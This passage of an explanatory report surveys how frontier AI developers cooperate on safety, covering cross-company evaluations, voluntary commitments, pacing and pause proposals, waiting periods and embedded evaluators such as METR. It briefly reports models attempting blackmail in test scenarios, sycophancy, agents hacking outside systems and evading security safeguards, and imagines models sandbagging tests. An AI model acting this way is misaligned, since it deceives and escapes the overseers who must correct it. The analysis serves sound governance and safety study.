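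Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated situations, many of them run by an AI agent that played the other characters. It found that o3 behaved at least as well as Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse, including requests about making drugs and biological weapons. Every model except o3 was somewhat sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. All the models, Anthropic's included, at least sometimes tried to blackmail their operator in scenarios designed to encourage it.

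OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at following a developer's standing instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On difficult factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but gave more false answers. Which is safer depends on the use. A doctor may prefer a model that admits when it doesn't know, but a model that declines most questions is less useful.

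Both companies published results that favored the other's models, which makes the exercise more credible than a company's report on itself. But each had designed its tests with its own models in mind and knew those models better, so the comparisons were not exact. The exercise also came too late to affect any release decision, because it covered only models already on sale and both companies had released newer ones by the time the results appeared.

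OpenAI and Anthropic called the exercise a pilot. In the agreements developers have made since then, outside assessors do the checking, so no competitor gets early access to an unreleased model.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House, set out in the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They agreed to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are all a thief needs to run it). They also promised to help outsiders report flaws, label AI-generated content, publish their models' limitations, research AI's risks to society and use AI on major social problems. Nine more companies signed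 over the following year.

Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They listed in detail what a company keeping the eight promises would do, then looked for public evidence of each action. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

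This method measures what companies disclose. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would score zero, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defenses in public. Disclosure can also hide poor practice. OpenAI's high score in 2025 did not guarantee that it would act on its own staff's warnings. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

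At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Each company agreed to specify in its framework which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

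The Seoul promises led companies to publish safety frameworks. Twelve had done so by the time Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, which suggests that most companies could improve a lot just by imitating their rivals. The scores don't measure whether companies kept their Seoul promises, because none of them promised to meet the standards of those industries.

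In the one public dispute over a specific model, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in August 2025 of breaking its Seoul promises. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March but published details of its safety testing only weeks later. Google said it was honoring its commitments. The Seoul text included no penalties and no arbiter for such disputes.

The Seoul promises let each company choose its own limits. If a model came close to a limit, the company could move the limit, and competitors would have no grounds to complain. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and the Seoul promises didn't prevent it.

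### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of rival companies made a joint request to the US government. "Pacing the Frontier" asks it to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI research. It doesn't ask any company to slow down now. The government could grant the request in full, for instance by funding research into how to monitor training runs, without delaying any model.

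The statement had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, on July 28, the day it came out, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

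Many of the signatories were senior, including Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count by company from that first day, with 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI, and 199 at Google and Google DeepMind. These are 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of each company's staff on LinkedIn. The percentages are rough, because LinkedIn profiles are an unreliable guide to headcount and many employees don't work on AI models. Mowshowitz thinks the organizers concentrated on senior staff, so the percentages may understate support among the people who decide what to build.

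Mowshowitz's list of prominent signatories does not include Altman, Hassabis or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and he also found xAI conspicuously missing. Meta's chief scientist signed the statement, but Zuckerberg was openly hostile to the idea behind it. On the day it appeared, Zuckerberg complained that rival developers' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

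The people who signed want the tools for different reasons. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee, who writes as viemccoy, opposes stopping and hopes only to gain time for alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. They agree that nobody could slow all frontier AI development today, even if everyone wanted to.

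Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the signatories could just stop, since they were worried about their own companies. This is unfair to most of them, who don't control their companies. The objection is stronger against Amodei, though according to the statement, a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. Other critics suspect leading companies of using safety to keep out smaller competitors. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the statement was too weak because it refers to "emerging risks" rather than the destruction of civilization.

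The statement is better evidence of what its signatories believe than of what they intend to do. More than a thousand people with inside knowledge said that AI progress might soon outrun their ability to control it, at a time when their employers were trying to sell AI products. Nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, so some of them probably feared consequences for signing. But signatories could support research into a future slowdown without being willing to accept one, which would be much harder.

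### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. Nvidia is best known for making the chips that the other companies use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI.

The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, as Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

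1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
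4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

Banks and other large companies have long organized their risk management in a similar way. The design would give the auditor and the board committee their own routes to information, which would help with a failure like the one the New York Times described, in which staff raise a concern and executives ignore it. But it doesn't specify how dangerous a model has to be before the company must hold it back, so a company could have all four layers and still release a model that its auditor thought unsafe.

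The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal duties for now, though it mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) found no penalty for a company that breaks the agreement. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators, and they don't have to publish what the evaluators find.

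Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu reads this as a sign that Sacks considered the job done. The administration had already made one voluntary deal that summer, a framework for frontier models that came out of an August meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The administration kept the rules private, and smaller developers objected (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

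Outsiders can't easily judge what the six have done under the accord because, without a duty to publish, a company that complies fully can look much the same as one that hardly complies. Some of what looks like compliance began before the accord. OpenAI has had a board safety committee since 2024, and Anthropic had promised to admit embedded evaluators before it signed. In November, the consultancy EY published a guide for directors, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). It treats the accord as a reason for boards to oversee AI more actively, which suggests that the accord's influence may reach beyond the signatories, but advice to directors isn't evidence that any developer has changed its practice.

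### A standards body and the Paris Call

Three of the six had already started on common standards. On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies modeled it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

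Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Li Jia's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of The Information's story, adds that Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

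The new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting accidents, and accredit auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, which could fix a weakness of the Seoul text. The founders have not said how it would enforce anything. Li reports that they were still debating whether it should test models itself, and that they did not expect its first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models (models whose weights anyone can download). Some people in the industry fear that the founders will write rules that shut those developers out.

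In November, six countries and ten AI companies signed French president Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Macron also prioritized faster sharing of alerts after serious incidents. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the text as published by the Dutch government, acknowledges that no state or company can manage all the risks alone. But it sets no shared limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. The United States and China did not sign.

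The membership of these arrangements overlaps only in part:

| | Frontier Model Forum | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | White House accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
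| Nvidia | No | Joined later | Joined later | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every column. A slowdown would also need at least Google, and probably Meta and xAI. Each of those three has stayed out of at least one joint effort that Anthropic and OpenAI joined.

### What cooperation has cost the companies

Sharing jailbreaks takes a company some staff time and makes its own product safer. Signing the White House accord or the Paris Call takes even less effort if the company already has most of the controls. Testing a model before release is more expensive, since it requires skilled people and can delay any revenue from the model by days or weeks. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic also accepted some risk to their reputations.

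Only the Seoul promises directly limited what a company could build or sell, and each company set its own limit. None of the other arrangements obliges a developer to give up a training run or a product because a rival has done the same. These arrangements may have raised the companies' trust in each other, but they have hardly changed what a company gains by racing. Of the games in the previous section, more trust could be enough if the companies are in a stag hunt, but it would achieve little in a prisoner's dilemma.

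When frontier models were held back in 2026, it was usually by a government or a company acting alone. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that summer to comply with US export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials decided the model had similar capabilities. OpenAI's pause in training after the July break-in and Anthropic's delay in November were the companies' own decisions, and neither depended on a rival doing the same.

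## How would a coordinated pause or slowdown work?

In March 2023, an open letter asked every laboratory to pause for a fixed time, regardless of what its models could do. *Coordinated pausing*, a GovAI paper by Alaga and Schuett published that September, set out a detailed design in which developers would instead pause when a test found a dangerous capability in a model, and resume only after they had dealt with it.

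### Five steps

1. Developers or outside assessors run dangerous-capability evaluations on every frontier model.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to any already on sale, and holds back related research papers.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
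4. The developer isolates the failed model, guards it more closely against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. The developers resume work once the model meets a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett suggest a stricter threshold for resuming than for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. Otherwise a developer could get its model just under the stopping threshold, resume training and cross it again within days.

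Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The respondents did not have to define "sufficiently dangerous", and Alaga and Schuett don't define it either. They want the threshold to be high enough to make pauses rare but low enough to catch every model that could do severe harm, and they leave open how to achieve both.

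### Four ways to run it

The same five steps could rest on public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or the law. The choice determines who has power over the pause:

| | Voluntary pausing | Pausing agreement | Shared auditor | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Developers or outsiders | An outside auditor | The shared auditor | An outside auditor |
| How rivals find out | From published results | The developer tells them | The auditor tells them | The regulator tells them |
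| Who enforces the pause | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers apply pressure | The other developers, through penalties in the contract | The auditor | The regulator |
| Who decides when to resume | Each developer | The developers together | The auditor | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing needs no negotiation or new law, and public opinion can shift faster than anyone can amend a contract. However, developers that run their own tests can deliberately or accidentally run them in a way that keeps their models below the threshold. Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other versions.

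Even if companies signed a binding agreement to pause, a developer could pay the penalty and keep training, because courts in many countries can't easily force a company to do what it has promised. To prevent this, the penalty would have to exceed what the developer gains by racing, like the fine in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Such an agreement between competitors might also break antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer could instead sign separately with the Frontier Model Forum, which could make pausing a condition of membership. The Forum's members have so far agreed only to share information.

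Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor offers the best balance between what would help society and what companies might accept. All the developers would face the same tests, and an auditor with access to their models could see, to some extent, whether they had stopped. In 2023 only one organization, ARC Evals (later METR), seemed able to do the job. The companies would have to trust the auditor a great deal, since its judgment could cost them billions of dollars.

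If the law required developers to take part, a regulator could investigate and fine even those that never wanted to. The regulator would decide when work resumes, on the auditor's advice.

### An imagined case with four developers

Suppose four developers, A to D, have hired the same auditor. A has the most capable models, B and C are a few months behind, and D is a year behind. During each training run, the auditor asks 50 people with no laboratory experience to attempt, with the model's help, a harmless procedure that takes the same skills as making a virus. The model fails if more than 20% succeed.

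A has its first chance to cheat when it hands over its new model. It could submit an early, weaker version, or train the model to do badly whenever it recognizes a biology test.

Eleven of the 50 people succeed, or 22%. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35%, and A asks for a second trial. The auditor must decide whether A should stop training in the meantime. If the first result was a fluke, stopping will cost A a lot of money for nothing. If it wasn't, and A keeps training, the model will become more dangerous while the auditor repeats the test.

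After the auditor declares a failure and developer A stops the run, someone must judge which of A's other models are "similar". Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria but don't choose a measure. A will argue for a narrow definition, because a broad one could take its best-selling product off the market. A could also continue the work under another project's name. Alaga and Schuett would stop A from publishing related research, but they are less sure about stopping the research itself.

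Next, the auditor warns the other three companies. It has to tell them enough to recognize a similar model without explaining how A built one. B has a model of about the same size, so it pauses. B has also published the weights of a smaller model that the auditor considers similar, and nobody can recall those. C says its own model has a different design and keeps training while the auditor investigates, so B begins to suspect it is falling behind C for no reason. D has nothing comparable in training and gains time to catch up. Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer in D's position might want to trigger a pause, which would be easier if each company had its own auditor and any one auditor could make every company pause.

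A finds that much of the model's skill comes from a set of virology papers in its training data, and trains the model to refuse questions on the subject. The auditor must judge whether this removed the skill or only suppressed it, in which case a jailbreak may bring it back. A could also train the model on questions like the auditor's, so that it passes the test but remains dangerous. Meanwhile, B can use its idle chips for experiments that will improve its next model.

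After two months, A's model passes a harder set of tests, but B's does not. The auditor has to decide whether A may resume alone, which would let the company that triggered the pause pull further ahead. Every extra week costs the developers revenue, and all four pay the auditor's fees.

The scheme could still be useful, because a shared auditor would catch some dangerous models that a developer's own managers might let through. But it would need firm rules on similarity and retests in place before the first failure, because any rule made afterwards would favor one of the companies. It would also need to count accidents as triggers, since OpenAI learned in July how dangerous its agents were from their attack on another company rather than from a failed test.

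### The assist clause

In its June 2026 essay, the Anthropic Institute wrote that a credible pause would require developers to agree on what triggers it, what ends it, and who adjudicates. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a shared auditor could adjudicate, but the developers would still have to set the thresholds.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that gets close to artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. This "assist clause" has only a rough trigger, and the Charter's example of a typical one is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI itself would judge the rival's chances and whether the rival was careful enough. The clause has no end condition because it describes something closer to a merger than a pause.

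In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, removing a competitor or reducing enmity usually makes a race safer, and the clause would do both. It would not necessarily slow anyone down. With one fewer rival to fear, the leader could take more time, but it could also use OpenAI's staff and computing power to go faster.

### Limits on the speed of progress

Developers could also keep working under a shared speed limit. Altman and Brockman proposed something like this on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism is fair unless the limits are numerical and developers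 can't change them at will.

Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested comparing developers by perplexity, a number that measures how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69. Developers would promise not to train models to a perplexity below an agreed level until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a stated milestone.

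Pachocki also published OpenAI's results for 13 models, measured on code that was not in their training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, OpenAI makes a year's worth of the earlier progress in about seven weeks. If this continues, developers could within months reach a limit that looks distant today.

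Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, reveals little about specific dangers and doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a company could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would be almost as capable as any other, but its perplexity on ordinary English text would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

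Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worry more about overhang, progress that builds up unused while a limit is in place. Researchers would keep discovering better training methods even if they couldn't use them in a large run. When the limit ended, or when one company broke it, capabilities could jump most of the way to where they would have been without it. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit because they think the time gained would usually be worth the faster progress later. They want a third party to judge compliance, while Pachocki didn't name one.

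A limit on computing power would also restrict the research behind new methods. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written a week after the July employees' statement, suggested that each company use at least 70% of its computing power to run models for customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. The companies would keep most of their revenue, which would help them pay for data centers they have already ordered. Requiring them to use 100% for customers would amount to a pause.

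Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish nearly all their safety research. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would be funding discoveries that its rivals could use for free. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the results less relevant to their real models. A company could also get around the 70% rule by selling computing power to a customer that used it to produce training data and sold the data back.

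### Waiting periods

A new model is most useful to its developer for helping to build the next one. Amodei wants developers to wait before using it that way, initially for 60 to 90 days, and compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The AI Futures Project suggested waiting about nine months. The public might then get each model before the developer's researchers could use it for AI research, and society would have more warning of what was coming.

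annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out a version in detail. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model. It sends an auditor a hash of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. Until a set number of days after that, staff may use the copy only for safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named copy early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

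The developer could continue training during the wait. annawang chose this partly because a ban on further training would give developers a reason to save and test fewer copies. A waiting period has a clear end, unlike a pause after a failed test. But someone still has to judge which new models are capable enough to need a wait, and what counts as using a model for AI research.

### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's delay

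Amodei's September plan for pacing has three steps. In the first, each frontier developer individually brings in embedded evaluators, who check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. In the second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order, but he considers the first essential for checking any promise to slow down.

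Anthropic had already committed to the first step. In November it also moved towards slowing down by postponing pretraining of its next model from that month to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

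Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to alignment and other safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Over six weeks, that is at least 600 person-weeks of work. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for capabilities research.

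These steps have a trigger and an end condition of sorts, but Anthropic itself decides whether they have been met. A reader of StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be spending the time on later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement, but the embedded evaluators might be able to.

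Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, when it had been a public company for less than two weeks. A single day's trading can have many causes, but the rise is some evidence against the fear that any company's share price will fall if it slows down.

In September, OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). That month, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Two leading developers have now slowed down within three months of each other, without agreeing to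 do so.

### Why a six-week delay may buy only three days

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The group used a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research to compare when dangerous capabilities would arrive with and without the delay. The model's assumptions are uncertain, so it produces a range of results. Lifland thinks the median estimate is slightly too low.

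Postponing one training run by six weeks can delay Anthropic's progress by only a few days, because its staff can keep running experiments with help from the existing Claude models. When pretraining starts in January, they will have better methods than they had in November, so they will train a better model than they would have then.

Anthropic mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers. If research would go 6% faster with the new model than with the current one, then by going without it for 42 days Anthropic would lose about two and a half days of research. The 6% is invented, and the AI Futures Project's computer model is far more elaborate, but the example shows how the loss can be so small.

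A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. The estimates in the last column of this table come from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's model. The other estimates are Lifland's.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
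|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A wait can delay later milestones by more than its own length. Suppose the speed of research depends only on AI, and researchers can use only models that are at least *L* days old. By the time research has become *R* times faster, they will be roughly *L* × ln *R* days behind where they would have been without the wait, as long as *L* is short compared with the time research takes to double in speed. A 14-day wait therefore adds about 10 days of delay for each doubling. If AI never speeds up research, *R* stays at 1 and the wait causes no delay. The AI Futures Project points out that people who doubt recursive self-improvement should therefore have little objection to the rule.

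The estimates for waiting periods assume that the rule covers every improvement throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment at one company. Gould and Bostock also explain that during a wait, researchers can still use the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Waiting would have even less effect if a company released many small improvements and claimed that none of them advanced the frontier.

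Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing how much of its lead Anthropic would lose, while the AI Futures Project estimated how long the delay would postpone danger. The two are connected, because if Anthropic's research continues almost as before, the company probably loses much less than six weeks of its lead. The delay may still be worthwhile for other reasons. For example, better security could stop someone from stealing the next model, even if that model arrives only three days later.

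### What would developers do with the extra time?

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to work on alignment. He compares alignment research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

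Amodei may have been right about alignment research in 2023, but a pause then could have had other uses. Developers could have improved their security, and governments could have trained auditors and tried out rules. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down early sets a precedent and teaches institutions how to do it. Amodei says more time would help the public decide how to use AI, which was also true in 2023.

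Pachocki says that progress on safety has usually come with progress on capabilities. For example, developers could not monitor a model's written reasoning until they had built models that reasoned in writing. If the next important safety method also depends on a more capable model, researchers limited to today's models would run out of useful work during a long pause. Yet Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on such monitoring as its models improve, which is an argument for spending longer with models that people can still monitor.

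Amodei's proposals don't seem to provide as much time as he says he wants. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, about a third of a year. If the delay grows in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months. Limits on pretraining or computing power could add to the delay, but developers would then have to agree on much more than a waiting period.

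The AI Futures Project thinks that even two years would be too few. Lifland writes that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The group's example, which uses made-up but plausible numbers, shows why it is dissatisfied with a modest slowdown. The group put the chance that AI irreversibly takes control from people at 75% if development goes at full speed, and at around 40% under strict limits on risk that still kept the United States ahead of China.

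Lifland therefore recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the pause to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. The group had been less certain in August, when some members thought it clearly good to start slowing down aggressively right away and others thought it neutral or only slightly good.

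A month of slowdown may be more useful later than now, which is one reason to hesitate about pausing today. More capable AI systems could do much of the safety research, and moving too fast would be more dangerous. A company that uses up its willingness to slow down now might not slow down then. But developers that plan to slow down later may never do it, because they could keep disagreeing about whether the time has come until it is too late.

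Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he doesn't want to delay its benefits, which he thinks could include curing most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that developers can do this safely without arguing for it. Whether they can is the most important disagreement between Amodei and the AI Futures Project. If careful work over a year or two can make AI safe, a long pause would mostly delay cures, but if the work takes a decade, a short pause would leave most of the danger in place.

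Nobody knows how long the work will take, which is a good reason to end a slowdown when researchers reach a result rather than on a set date. Pachocki's proposed limit, for example, would stay in force until developers could monitor their models well enough. Developers would have to define that milestone before they knew which of them would reach it first.

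## How could an agreement be checked, and what if some developers stay out?

A developer that agrees to slow down will want to know whether its rivals are doing the same. Suppose companies A and B promise not to start pretraining a larger model before January and to wait 60 days before using any new model for AI research. Customers never see this work, so A could break both promises without B noticing for months.

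### What can a rival find out?

B would need several kinds of information about A, most of which A keeps secret:

| What B needs to know | Visible from outside | Visible from inside | Hard to detect even from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a large training run has begun | Rough signs, such as new data centers | Job schedules and saved copies of the model | A run divided into smaller ones |
| How much computing power it used | Estimates of how many chips A owns | Logs from the chips | Chips that A rents through another company |
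| Test results | Tests of released models | Results for unreleased models | A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test |
| Internal use of new models | Almost nothing | Access logs and conversations with staff | Capabilities research that staff describe as safety work |

B can't inspect A's logs, because they would reveal how A trains its models. An evaluator could inspect them for B and report only whether A had started a run above the agreed size. One evaluator, METR, has already worked inside several rivals at once. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write before they answer, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But METR was assessing whether AI agents might act against the companies' wishes, and none of the four had promised to slow down.

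The evaluator also has to be involved early in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. Tests at release also could not help enforce a promise about pace, because the training run would already be over.

### METR at Anthropic

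Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff received company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

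METR had worked under much tighter terms before. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, but reviewers who know that a company can block their work may soften it in advance.

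An assessment that METR published in November gives a better idea of what an evaluator can learn inside a company. From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, who held about 15 interviews (Bot Mutiny). In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. It was less certain in the private version (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just below 2 times, and it thought the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators.

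The difference matters because Anthropic uses a doubling of AI progress as one test for a highly capable model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A rival that had promised to pause when Anthropic crossed that threshold would have wanted to know in July, but METR's review came out in November.

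Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted key evidence and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them.

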